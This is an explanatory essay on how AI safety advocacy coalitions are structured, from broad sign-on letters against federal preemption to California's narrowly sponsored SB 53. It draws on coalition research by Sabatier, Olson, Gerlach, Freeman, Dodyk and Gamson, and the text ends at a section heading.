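# How coalitions for AI safety are organised: loose networks, focused campaigns and rival companies

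## What is an advocacy coalition, and what makes it loose or focused?

An advocacy coalition is a group of separate organisations that coordinate to change or defend a public policy. Organisations that want artificial intelligence (AI) made safer often act through coalitions, and these coalitions vary widely in structure.

Two American cases give an idea of the range. In June 2026 more than 130 organisations put their names to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter asking the leaders of Congress to reject a draft federal law that would stop the states from regulating the development of AI for three years. Unions and consumer groups signed it, and so did songwriters, parents' groups and a ceramics centre in Baltimore. In California the year before, just three organisations sponsored SB 53, a state bill on the risks of the largest AI models: Encode, the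 Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. (A sponsor, in Californian usage, is an outside group that promotes a bill together with the legislator who carries it.)

Economic Security California Action also signed the 2026 letter. So "loose" and "focused" describe arrangements between organisations, and one organisation can take part in both kinds.

### Coalitions and their neighbours

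Sociologists use a definition close to the one above. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of research on protest alliances, describes coalitions as collaborations in which distinct organisations pool resources to pursue shared goals. A single organisation has one board and one budget, and its director can tell the staff what to do, whereas the members of a coalition can refuse or leave. *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006), a study of the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization, therefore treats coalitions as arrangements in which somebody has to keep managing the members' conflicts.

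A social movement is wider than a coalition. Diani and Bison (2004), in *Organizations, coalitions, and movements*, distinguish the two by identity. People in a movement belong to dense informal networks and share an identity, whereas coalition partners ally for a specific goal without a strong bond of that kind. For example, a Baltimore potter and a union organiser can sign the same letter about AI without feeling any kinship. Movements normally contain coalitions, but a coalition can exist without a movement.

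A trade association is a single organisation that represents the interests of its members, which are firms in one line of business. Trade associations are a large part of ordinary lobbying. Andrews and Edwards (2004), in *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process*, cited a survey by the political scientist Jack Walker in which 38% of the interest groups based in Washington came from the for-profit sector, against about 24% that had formed around an idea or a cause. They also quoted a common test for cause-based groups, which is that the group seeks a collective good that will not selectively and materially benefit its own members. A trade association fails that test, though it can still join a coalition. The test is hard to apply to an AI company that joins a safety coalition, because the company may care about the cause and also gain commercially from the rule it supports.

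### Four features under two words

The terms "loose" and "focused" combine four separate features of a coalition, although people use them as if they were the two ends of one scale. The features are how many members the coalition has, who decides, how broad its demand is, and how long the members mean to stay together.

Coalitions differ in who makes the decisions. At one extreme, each group decides only for itself. An example is a sign-on letter, a public text that groups endorse without taking on further duties. Joining one takes very little effort. The list of signers on the June 2026 letter includes "Minnesota State Senate" and "Venice", which look like unchecked form entries. At the other extreme, a few people control the strategy and the message for everyone. In between, some coalitions have a lead organisation that manages the work on behalf of the others, and some authorise a steering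 group, a small body of members, to decide for the whole coalition.

Coalitions also vary in how long they last. Van Dyke and Amos distinguished "event coalitions", which groups form to plan and hold a single protest, from formal, named alliances that last for years. In between, groups may work together on one event after another while keeping their own structures and goals.

With these features in hand, the two main terms can be stated exactly. A loose network is a coalition whose members share a broad aim but take no decisions that bind one another. A focused campaign is an effort with one specific demand, few decision-makers and central control of strategy and message. Both are pure types, and real coalitions tend to mix them:

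| Case | Members | Who decides | Demand | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Congress, June 2026 | More than 130 | Each group, for itself | Narrow: reject one bill | One letter, within a longer campaign |
| Sponsors of SB 53, California | Three, working with a senator | The senator and the sponsors | Fairly narrow: pass one bill | Several years |
| Student protest at Merced, California, November 2016 | A handful of campus groups | The groups together, informally | Broad: opposition to the newly elected president | One event |

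The letter is loose in its membership and decision-making, but its demand is very narrow. The student protest that Van Dyke and Amos used as their opening example had few member groups and a very broad grievance. SB 53 comes closest to the pure focused type, but the fit is imperfect. The bill combined safety disclosures with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and it had many more supporters than sponsors. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the governor's signature as the end of a multi-year campaign, so a small group with a narrow aim can last for years.

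People can also support the same narrow demand for very different reasons. The signers of the June 2026 letter gave reasons ranging from sexualised chatbot conversations with children to biased hiring software and biological weapons. Van Dyke and Amos described a similar mix in the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century, which the sociologist Jeffrey Haydu studied. Western farmers joined it because they feared big business in the East. Temperance women believed that impure food led to drink. The National Consumers' League saw protecting the household as women's work. Haydu concluded that these differences helped to make the alliance broad. Van Dyke and Amos interpreted his result more cautiously, suggesting that casual alliances can do without a common ideology but closer ones need more shared beliefs. That seems right, and it means that how many members a coalition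 can hold depends partly on how much it asks them to do together.

### The advocacy coalition framework

Most academic work on the subject starts from the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s to explain how policy changes over ten years or more. Their basic unit was the "policy subsystem", which consists of a topic, a territory and the people who regularly try to shape policy on that topic there. AI regulation in California would be one. In their framework, a coalition could include officials, scientists and journalists as well as lobbyists. On this view, Scott Wiener, the state senator who carried SB 53, belonged to the coalition behind the bill.

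In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) set out two conditions for membership in a coalition: shared beliefs and coordination. The beliefs come in three layers. "Deep core" beliefs are general values, such as how far a government should restrain private business. "Policy core" beliefs concern how serious the problem at hand is, what causes it and who ought to act. "Secondary" beliefs concern instruments and details. Allies are supposed to share the policy core, and Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to give up secondary points long before admitting a weakness in the core. On AI, the belief that advanced models could cause mass deaths would belong to the policy core, while a view on how much revenue should bring a developer under the strictest duties would be secondary. California's legislators raised that revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500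 million to meet opponents' objections, but kept the bill's central purpose.

Allies coordinate weakly when they exchange information or adjust their actions to stay out of each other's way, and strongly when they make a plan together and carry it out. Signing a letter is near the weak end of this range, and jointly running a campaign for a bill is near the strong end.

Each group in a coalition could let the others do the work and still enjoy the result, which economists call free riding. Weible and Nohrstedt used the framework to explain why groups coordinate anyway. People who already agree spend less effort on reaching agreement, and much coordination is weak and so takes little effort. Bitter conflict also produces what Sabatier and his colleagues called the "devil shift", a tendency to exaggerate the power and malice of one's opponents, which makes staying out look more dangerous than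 it is. Weible and Ingold (2018), in *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?*, also treat threat as central, arguing that people stay mobilised because they know a rival coalition will go on working if they stop.

The groups that oppose federal preemption (a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same matter) are a fair test of these ideas. *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025) says that coalitions of convenience, whose members hold different beliefs and goals, are likely to be short-lived. The signers of an earlier letter, from Demand Progress (2025), said they expected to disagree about other parts of the same budget package, but wrote that on preemption "we are united". A year later, the groups behind a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026) still called themselves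 a coalition, and some signers of the 2025 letter, such as the digital rights group Access Now, signed again in June 2026. They also had a rival, as Weible and Ingold would predict. In January 2026 several organisations signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which asked Congress for a temporary override. A shared threat can evidently hold a mixed alliance together for a year, but it is too early to know whether it can do so for a decade, the period that Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith had in mind.

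There is good evidence that shared beliefs help bring coalitions together, but their influence depends on political institutions. Satoh and colleagues compared climate policy in nine countries and found that organisations stuck more closely to like-minded partners where institutions favour simple majority rule, and cooperated more with those who disagreed with them where institutions require broad consensus. The United States fits neither type neatly, because its strong federalism spreads power out.

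For anyone setting up a coalition, a more serious complaint is that the framework's users have paid little attention to how coalitions run. Schlager (1995), in *Policy making and collective action*, argued that they had not carefully addressed how coalitions form and maintain themselves. Even when members agree, someone has to call meetings and settle disputes. Nearly thirty years later, Nohrstedt and Heinmiller (2024), in *Advocacy coalitions as political organizations*, found much the same gap. They wrote that researchers had mainly identified and described coalitions and had largely overlooked what coalitions do as political organisations. They named four matters that needed study: what leads members to engage in joint strategies, how well a coalition mobilises resources, whether it gains influence, and whether people perceive it as a political entity in its own right.

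A rough count supports them. For *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025) collected 742 papers, published up to June 2020, that mentioned advocacy coalitions in the title, abstract or keywords. After filtering for work that dealt with coordination, they were left with 45, about 6%. The filtering relied partly on keywords and will have missed some papers, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion.

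The framework may also be less suited to a subject as young as AI. Weible and Henry observed in *Advocacy Coalitions* that the standard picture of a coalition fits best when an issue is long established and the conflict is intense. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American legislators, found that early AI policy had neither an established subsystem nor settled coalitions. The letters of 2025 and 2026 suggest that sides have begun to form since then. The framework is therefore a reasonable guide to who is likely to ally with whom on AI, but it is little help in deciding whether those allies should have a steering group.

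### Who advocates for AI safety, and how

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 is a fair summary of what the specialist safety groups fear. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), it covers a single incident in which an AI model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder or theft if a human did it. Many groups in the broader alliances worry more about harms that have already happened, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that push teenagers toward suicide.

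So they ask governments for different things. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), and not to punish whistleblowers. It doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030. The signers of the June 2026 letter instead asked Congress for a federal minimum that states could still exceed.

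Several types of organisation make these demands. Research institutes produce analysis and lend expertise. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) listed several that appeared within a few years of each other, including the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 and the AI Now Institute in 2017. Research and advocacy overlap, and AI Now, for example, signed the June 2026 letter. Lobbying groups such as Encode work on particular bills. American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, so some groups pair a charity with an organisation that may lobby freely, as Demand Progress does with its Education Fund. Protest groups such as PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of more powerful models, hold demonstrations. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Frontier AI companies, which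 develop the most capable models, also take part. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53, a law that regulates its own business.

These bodies can try to persuade officials privately, through meetings, briefings and help with drafting, or they can apply public pressure, through the press, petitions, demonstrations and elections. Scholars call these insider and outsider strategies, though they disagree about which tactics count as which. Andrews and Edwards noted that political scientists often count a postcard campaign as an outsider tactic, while scholars of social movements usually reserve the term for threats, disruption or illegal acts. According to *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy*, the usual assumption is that groups with good access to policymakers use insider strategies and the rest have to use outsider ones. AI safety groups often use both. Encode was co-sponsoring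 SB 53 with a senator when it issued a press release applauding his amendments (Encode AI, 2025). The June 2026 letter was addressed to four congressional leaders by name and went out to the press the same day under the headline *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

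## By what means does a coalition's structure change its influence?

A lawmaker who receives a letter with 130 names on it learns that many organisations care about the subject. Political scientists call this signalling, and it is a common explanation of why large coalitions might have more influence than small ones. Another is that members pool their money, expertise and contacts. To gain either advantage, the members have to agree on what they want, and somebody has to do the work.

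### Signals and resources

A group that joins a coalition lends it a name and a reputation, according to *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* (Heaney and Leifeld, 2017), a study of American health lobbying. Lawmakers learn less from a coalition whose members usually agree. Dodyk, in *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions*, gives the example of the Coalition for Safe Affordable Food, which trade associations for biotechnology, groceries and farm chemicals used to fight mandatory labels on genetically modified food. Congress would have expected these three industries to agree. Groups that normally oppose one another send a stronger signal, because a lawmaker can infer that they had a good reason to put their differences aside. But an unusual alliance can also put lawmakers off. Heaney and Leifeld point out that party leaders may resent seeing their usual allies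 work with the other side.

A signal is also weaker when it takes little effort to send. Almost any group could easily sign the June 2026 letter against federal preemption, whereas a group that spends a year of staff time on a bill shows much more conviction. A lawmaker might reasonably give three committed sponsors as much weight as a hundred signatories. Researchers have found mixed evidence on whether coalitions win more often.

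Pooling resources can help a coalition even if no lawmaker ever sees its list of members. One organisation may have lawyers who can draft a bill, while another has supporters in a wavering legislator's district. In *Strange Bedfellows*, Phinney (2017) studied groups that lobbied for poor Americans in the years before the 1996 welfare reform, and argued that they made up for their lack of resources by working with very different partners. If that is right, the gain comes from the differences between members, and five think tanks with the same expertise and contacts would gain much less from working together.

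### Compromise and delay

Members who disagree have to settle for a demand that all of them can accept. Dodyk's other example is the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, in which companies such as BP and Caterpillar worked with environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund. Their 2009 plan had weak emissions targets and gave companies free pollution allowances. The House of Representatives passed a bill modelled on it, but the bill failed in the Senate. One case isn't enough to tell whether the compromise was worth making, since a stricter plan might not have passed even the House.

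Members of a coalition have to compromise less when they only want to stop something. Opponents of a bill need to agree that it is worse than nothing, but they can disagree about what should replace it. The signers of the June 2026 letter had very different worries about AI and would probably have found it much harder to write a bill together.

Reaching agreement also takes time. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay on the American women's liberation movement, observed that the number of interactions needed to involve everybody grows much faster than the group. If every member has to talk to every other, five members need 10 conversations, 15 need 105, and 130 need 8,385. Freeman thought a group that involved everyone in every decision could have only about five members. A steering group saves time because fewer people decide, but the other members must then accept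 decisions they did not make. This trade-off matters most near the end of a legislative session, when a bill's supporters may have a day to say whether they accept an amendment.

### Free riding

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of why members leave the work to others. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008), which restates his 1965 theory, uses the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. If the tariff passes, every farmer gets the higher price, including those who paid nothing toward the lobbying, and one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether it passes. So a farmer who thinks only of his own income will not pay.

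A group's size matters because it determines how much of the benefit each member gets. Suppose a campaign costs $20,000 and produces $100,000 of benefits, which the members share equally. In a group of two, each member gets $50,000 and would be willing to pay the whole cost alone. In a group of ten, each gets $10,000, so nobody would pay the whole cost alone. The ten could still agree to split it, but each would do even better if the other nine paid. Olson argued that small groups can usually bargain their way to a solution and that large ones can't, unless they have "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Doctors' associations, for example, offer their members insurance and journals. Ostrom recalled that this bleak view of voluntary cooperation became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

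Olson also expected members to share the burden unevenly. The member with the most to gain may find it worthwhile to act alone, and the others then have no reason to contribute. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". In a coalition for AI safety, the organisation that cares most about a bill could easily end up paying for the campaign while the rest contribute only their names.

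The theory implies that almost nobody has a strong material reason to pay for safer AI, because nearly everyone would benefit from it. A handful of large companies, by contrast, can organise against a rule quite easily. Olson noted that most consumers and taxpayers belong to no organisation that works mainly for their interests, while firms in concentrated industries often combine.

It is less clear how far the theory applies to groups that act from conviction. Olson's farmers want a higher price for their crop, but the staff of an advocacy group may care enough about the work to do it themselves. Such organisations have already solved the problem of getting individuals to pay for advocacy. But Heaney and Leifeld argue that a similar problem arises within the coalition, where some members attend meetings, draft letters and lobby while others take part in name only.

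Heaney and Leifeld interviewed congressional staff and representatives of interest groups and coalitions in American health policy. They found that members contributed more to coalitions that included groups close to both political parties. Existing ties between members also seemed to help, although that result depended on how the researchers set up their statistical model. They explain the first finding by arguing that groups regard a bipartisan coalition as a better investment. The cause could also run the other way, since a campaign that already looks likely to win will attract hard work and groups close to both parties.

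Parties can form a coalition in response to free riding. *Influence Activities, Coalitions, and Uniform Policies*, a theoretical article with applications to bank regulation, starts from the observation that when one rule covers everybody, each party is tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. A coalition helps only if its members can agree who does what, and a sign-on letter contains no such agreement.

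### Shared blame and the case for many centres

Coalition members can also suffer for one another's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 2% chance of causing a scandal in any year. A coalition of three then has a 6% chance of at least one scandal, and a coalition of 130 has a 93% chance. How badly a scandal hurts the other members depends on whether outsiders hold them responsible. Groups that only signed the same letter can usually claim that the culprit acted alone, which is harder for groups that share a name and a spokesperson.

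The anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine made this kind of separation part of their case for loose networks. In the late 1960s they studied the black power movement, the Pentecostal revival and the environmental movement. They thought that such movements, which observers often described as disorganised, had a distinct and effective form of organisation. It consisted of many groups that kept splitting and merging, with several rival leaders and no central command. Friendships, overlapping memberships and travelling speakers held the groups together.

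Gerlach (2001), in *The Structure of Social Movements*, lists seven advantages of this form, including that it is hard for opponents to destroy. If the police arrest one leader, others take over, and an informer in one group learns little about the rest. An FBI agent hunting for members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental network, said they were hard to catch.

Another advantage of a loose network is that its members can try different approaches. In the campaign to save California's redwoods, Earth First! used direct action against the loggers while the Environmental Protection Information Center worked through courts and legislators. Groups could copy whatever succeeded and disown whatever failed. When the demand for an end to economic growth alarmed the public, some environmentalists proposed "sustainable development" instead, without needing a central committee's approval.

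Radical groups can also make moderate ones look reasonable. Gerlach describes a leader of a long-established conservation group in Minnesota who warned legislators that if they did not protect a wilderness area, young people would join the radicals. On this account, a loose network can benefit from members who would embarrass a united organisation.

Gerlach (1971) wrote in *Movements of Revolutionary Change* that having several groups do the same job makes a movement more reliable only if one group's failure doesn't damage the others. The established conservation groups in his fieldwork doubted that they were protected in this way, and complained that the radicals would lose them the public's goodwill. Gerlach thought the established groups gained more from the radicals than they lost. Either view could be right in a particular case, depending a good deal on whether the public can tell the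 groups apart.

The evidence for Gerlach and Hine's view is suggestive at best, because they chose movements that were growing at the time and did not compare them with centralised movements that faced similar opposition. Gerlach wrote that splitting into competing sects was probably the key to the success of the Protestant Reformation, but nobody knows how a united Protestant church would have done.

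Gerlach also conceded that negotiating with such a network is difficult or impossible, because nobody can make decisions that bind all of it. An official who grants a concession to one group has no assurance that the others will stop protesting. A movement that wants to change a culture over decades can tolerate this weakness, but it is a serious problem for a coalition that has to bargain over the text of a bill.

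### Freeman on leaders whom nobody chose

Freeman had seen the same lack of central control in women's liberation groups and thought much less of it. The groups had deliberately avoided formal leaders, but she argued that they still had leadership, because any set of people who meet for long enough will develop some structure. Friends talk between meetings, trust one another's judgement and arrive with their minds made up. They become an elite, often without meaning to, and the group can't take away their power because it never gave it to them.

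The women's liberation movement had appointed no spokespeople, so journalists who wanted its views quoted women who were already well known. Freeman called these women "stars". Other members resented them for speaking on the movement's behalf but had no means of replacing them. Some stars left after bitter attacks, and others stopped feeling responsible to the movement.

She also thought unstructured groups were bad at getting things done, except when a group had a narrow task such as running a conference, was small and fairly uniform, communicated constantly, and did not depend on any one member's skills. These conditions never held on a national scale. Only formally structured bodies such as the National Organization for Women could run a national campaign, while the looser groups could just decide whether to support it. The organisations with staff and procedures set the movement's direction,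 so looseness did not keep power evenly spread across it.

Freeman's remedy was for groups to choose people democratically for specific tasks, hold them accountable to those who chose them, and rotate the tasks. She also wanted information to go to everyone as often as possible. She described her aim as a middle ground between domination and ineffectiveness, and did not want to copy traditional hierarchies.

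Anarchists objected to Freeman's argument. Black Rose's *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974) accused her of maligning leaderless groups. McQuinn, in *A Review of The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that her title was misleading, because if every group has a structure, then she was only claiming that formal organisations are better than informal ones. This seems a fair description of her position, but it doesn't answer her point about accountability.

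A better reason for caution is that Freeman wrote from experience, without a systematic comparison, and mostly about individuals in small groups. Unlike the women she described, each member of a coalition of organisations has its own staff and money, so it can leave and carry on working. The problem of stars applies more directly to coalitions, because journalists will pick a spokesperson for a loose network that has not agreed on one.

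Gerlach's and Freeman's accounts are largely compatible. Both saw that nobody could commit the whole movement to anything, but Gerlach was mainly interested in whether a movement could survive its opponents, and Freeman in whether it could carry out a plan.

### When a coalition hides what it knows

In *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, Dodyk (2024) built a mathematical model in which a coalition sometimes gives lawmakers no more information than its members would give separately. Many scholars assume that coalitions give more, because the members combine what they know, but Dodyk noted that nobody had tested this assumption.

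The model has two groups and one policymaker. Both groups want to change a policy, but they favour different versions of the change. For example, one might want AI companies to publish their safety plans, while the other wants outside auditors to inspect the companies. The policymaker cares only whether the policy works, not which version wins. Nobody knows in advance whether a given proposal is good. Each group can pay for one study of a proposal, and it can withhold the result but can't fake it.

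If the groups lobby separately, each can study and promote its own preferred proposal. If they form a coalition, they have to back a single proposal, and the second group sees the first group's result before deciding whether to do its own study. The policymaker adopts a proposal only if the chance that it is good reaches a threshold. The threshold represents the quality of the alternative, which may be the existing policy or the other side's best offer.

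Dodyk's illustrations use a proposal that has a 25% chance of being good. A favourable study raises this to 60%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 10%. Among 1,000 such proposals, we would expect 250 to be good and 750 to be bad. These probabilities imply that studies give a favourable result for 72% of the good proposals and 16% of the bad ones. That makes 300 proposals with a favourable result, of which 180, or 60%, are good.

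Now suppose that both groups study every proposal. Both results are favourable for about 130 good proposals and 19 bad ones, so a proposal with two favourable results has an 87% chance of being good. At least one result is favourable for about 230 good proposals and 221 bad ones. A policymaker who knows only that at least one result was favourable should therefore put the chance that the proposal is good at 51%.

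In the first case, the threshold is 0.7, so one favourable result (60%) isn't enough, but two (87%) are. Two groups that promote different proposals will both fail, because each proposal has only one study behind it. In a coalition, one group studies the joint proposal, and the other does a second study only if the first result is favourable. About 15% of the time, both results are favourable and the coalition shows both. Dodyk calls this pooling resources. The usual assumption holds here, because the coalition combines its information.

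The coalition also saves money. Groups with similar enough views could have backed the same midpoint without a formal coalition, but both would then have paid for a study every time, whereas the coalition needs only 1.3 studies on average. A coalition also lets groups cooperate when their views are further apart. On Dodyk's scale, a group gains nothing from a policy one unit away from its ideal. If a study costs a tenth of what a group would gain from its ideal policy, Dodyk's formulas imply that two groups can cooperate without a coalition when their ideals are up to about 1.15 units apart, and with one when they are up to about 1.47 units apart. Between those distances, the coalition gives the policymaker some well-supported proposals that she would otherwise never have seen.

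With a threshold of 0.5, one favourable result is enough for the policymaker to adopt a proposal. Two groups that lobby separately now compete. Each does a study and presents its own proposal if the result is favourable. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 51%, and any proposal the policymaker adopts has a 60% chance of being good.

A coalition can also have one group study the joint proposal and, if the result is bad, have the other group study it again. If the second result is good, they show only that one. The policymaker can't tell whether there was a bad first result, because studies cost money and the coalition may have done only one. She knows that coalitions do this, so she puts the chance that the proposal is good at 51% rather than 60%. That still passes the threshold, so she adopts the proposal.

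| Threshold | What the groups do | Chance that the policymaker adopts a proposal | Chance that an adopted proposal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Promote different proposals | 0% | – |
| 0.7 | Form a coalition and show two good results | 15% | 87% |
| 0.5 | Promote different proposals | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Form a coalition and show one good result | 45% | 51% |

About a third of the coalition's successes in the last row depend on hiding a bad result. In those cases one study had a good result and the other a bad one, so the chance that the proposal is good is only one in three, and the policymaker would refuse it if she saw both results. On average she still does slightly better than if she kept the existing policy, but her gain is only about a tenth of what it would be if the groups competed.

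Dodyk's slides describe this coalition as making adoption more likely. Its 45% chance is higher than the 30% for one group lobbying alone, but lower than the 51% for two groups competing. The groups may still prefer the coalition, because a 45% chance of a compromise can be worth more to each of them than the roughly 26% chance of getting its own version when they compete.

Whether groups prefer to join forces depends on how much they disagree. Groups with nearly identical aims would rather compete, since each is almost as happy with the other's proposal and two proposals have a better chance than one. When groups disagree strongly, no compromise is attractive enough to make both pay for research. So the hiding happens when disagreement is moderate. This is a problem for the signalling argument, because a lawmaker who sees two rather different groups agree on a compromise may take it as a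 sign of quality, when they may have joined forces partly to avoid showing her everything.

In the intermediate case, where the threshold is between about 0.51 and 0.60, one good result persuades the policymaker only if she believes the coalition did just one study. She can believe this when the groups are far enough apart that the second group has little reason to pay for research on the compromise. One group does the research, the other free-rides, and the coalition succeeds 30% of the time.

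These results depend on the strong assumptions that the policymaker cares only about quality, that the two groups are equally capable, and that knowing the quality of one proposal doesn't help in judging another, however similar. Dodyk admits that even slightly relaxing the last assumption changes the analysis, although the main message broadly holds. An earlier model by David Martimort and Aggey Semenov led to the opposite prediction about when coalitions serve the public, and Dodyk knew of no evidence that could settle the disagreement.

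The favourable result from the first case does not always hold either. In one version in the slides, the groups can design their own research and choose how revealing it will be. A coalition of groups with different expertise then informs the policymaker about more aspects of a proposal, but the information it reveals is not necessarily more useful to her. Only competition between the groups reliably produces better information in that version.

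The model also leaves out much of ordinary politics, including elections, public pressure, campaign money, coalitions of more than two groups, and journalists or opponents who might find the missing study. Perhaps most importantly, its groups lobby only once, whereas real lobbyists usually need the same legislators again the following year. A legislator who catches a coalition hiding a bad result will be much harder for it to persuade of anything else.

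## What have studies found about which coalitions win?

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by comparing campaigns that won with campaigns that lost. Sociologists have mostly studied protest groups, and political scientists have studied lobbying coalitions. Both have found that some structures are correlated with success, but have had much more trouble showing that the structures caused it.

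### Gamson's 53 protest groups

The best-known comparison is *The Strategy of Social Protest*, which the sociologist William Gamson published in 1975. He drew a random sample of 53 organisations, many of them trade unions, that had challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Because he studied single organisations, his results apply to coalitions only indirectly.

Giugni's (1994) review, *The outcomes of social movements*, describes Gamson's two measures of success. A group won "acceptance" if its opponents came to recognise it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. It won "new advantages" if the people it meant to help gained something during the challenge or in its aftermath. According to a textbook chapter, *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, 58% of the groups won at least one of the two. Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, reports that 49% won most or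 all of the new advantages they wanted. So about 31 groups had some success, of which 26 won new advantages and five won acceptance but little or nothing for the people they represented. An AI safety coalition that got a seat on an advisory committee but no change in policy would be in the same position as those five.

Gamson counted a group as bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, kept a list of its members and had at least three levels of internal division. He counted it as centralised if a dominant leader or a central committee ran it. Groups with both features brought about policy change 75% of the time, against 15% for groups with neither, according to *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?* (2024), a student essay that cites Gamson's book. This seems to favour the focused campaign over the loose network. But the two features can combine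 in four ways, which leaves an average of about 13 groups per combination, so the gap would have been much smaller if three or four groups had fared differently.

Success may also have produced the structure. A union that wins a strike attracts members and dues, and can then afford an office and a membership list. Gamson's data on violence raise the same problem. Only six groups used violence. They won more often than others, but they used it sparingly and against much weaker targets, so it was probably more a sign of their strength than a cause of their success.

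Some of his other findings fit the theories well. Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and groups that gave their members selective incentives also did better, as Olson would have predicted. Groups that wanted to displace their opponents, for example by overthrowing the government or taking over a company, did worse. The 43% of groups that formally split were also less likely to succeed.

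### What the reanalyses found

Gamson published his complete data, so other researchers could check his work. They mainly objected that he used simple tables relating success to one feature at a time. If centralised groups also tended to have modest goals, such a table can't show which of the two helped. The sociologist Morris Zelditch also doubted that the 53 cases were independent, because one group's success could depend on what happened to another.

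Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, reanalysed the data with statistical methods that consider several factors at once. They found that the best predictor of a group's success was not trying to displace its opponents, followed by its number of alliances, the absence of factional splits, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to use sanctions.

The finding in Gamson's data that comes closest to the subject of coalitions is that groups with many strong alliances did better than groups that fought alone. Steedly and Foley could explain most of the variation in success, but they had only 53 groups and many possible explanations, so some of that fit is likely to be luck. Other organisations may also prefer to ally with groups that already look likely to win.

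In a 1981 reanalysis, John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross found that bureaucracy and centralisation helped groups to win acceptance but not new advantages. A plausible explanation, given in the textbook chapter, is that officials find it easier to deal with a group that has identifiable leaders. If so, a formal structure will get a coalition more meetings, but not necessarily a law. In 1992 another team tested three versions of the data, two of which included corrections to Gamson's coding, and again found that groups did better if they avoided splits and did not try to displace their opponents. These two results have held up better than the one about bureaucracy.

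Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and rejected this approach, finding that neither organisation nor tactics affected success. He explained the pattern of wins better with a model in which a group had a fixed chance of success each year, whatever it did. The wins clustered in periods of national crisis, and the yearly chance of success almost exactly matched the yearly chance of a social upheaval.

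Under such a model, if the chance of winning is 5% a year, a group that lasts five years has a 23% chance of winning at some point, and one that lasts 20 years has a 64% chance. The second group is far more likely to win, even though its strategy is no better. Gamson disputed Goldstone's conclusions, and Steedly and Foley joined the debate, which was mostly about methods.

Organisation can still matter in Goldstone's model, because a group with staff and a steady income is more likely to exist when the crisis comes. The sociologists Daniel Cress and David Snow studied 15 American organisations that campaigned for homeless people, and their findings are consistent with this. The five that succeeded had all survived for at least a year, met regularly and kept running campaigns. Many loose networks would not meet even these modest conditions.

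The history of the United Farm Workers, a Californian union that won contracts from grape growers in the 1960s, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of organisation from those of circumstances. Marshall Ganz, who had been one of the union's leaders, credited its diverse leadership team and its regular, open meetings, which produced decisions that people then carried out. Craig Jenkins and Charles Perrow emphasised that in 1964 the government had ended a programme that brought in temporary workers from Mexico, whom growers had used to replace strikers. Without these workers, a strike hurt growers much more. The union also had help from churches, civic groups and officials. Both explanations could be true, and there is no way to test how the strike would have gone with weaker leadership.

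### Splits and quarrels

Gamson wrote that factionalism deserved its "sorry reputation". In *Infighting and Insurrection*, Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) object that he discussed disputes and divisions in general but measured only formal schisms. A group can argue for years without breaking up, and Gamson's data can't show whether such arguing does any harm.

The National Organization for Women, which Freeman regarded as one of the few feminist organisations able to run a national campaign, split twice in its early days. First, conservative members from Ohio left because it had decided to support abortion rights, and they later founded their own group. Then many members with ties to the labour movement left because it supported the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have overridden laws that protected working women. One participant wondered whether anybody would be left, but the organisation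 survived, and the women who left had somewhere else to go.

Later researchers found that quarrels can help or harm a movement. Robert Benford, who studied the campaign against nuclear weapons, found that infighting drained some organisations, energised others and encouraged groups to make their case in different ways. An older finding is that organisations rarely split if they ask little of their members and let them belong to other groups, but split much more often if they demand loyalty and agreement on principles. People who sign a letter make no commitment to stay together, so they can hardly split.

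In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics who study protest named internal conflict and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. They considered decentralised decision-making the least important factor, according to Social Change Lab's summary of the survey, *Expert survey on social movements and protest*. Many of them have presumably read Gamson, so their opinion is only partly independent of his results.

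### The case against formal organisation

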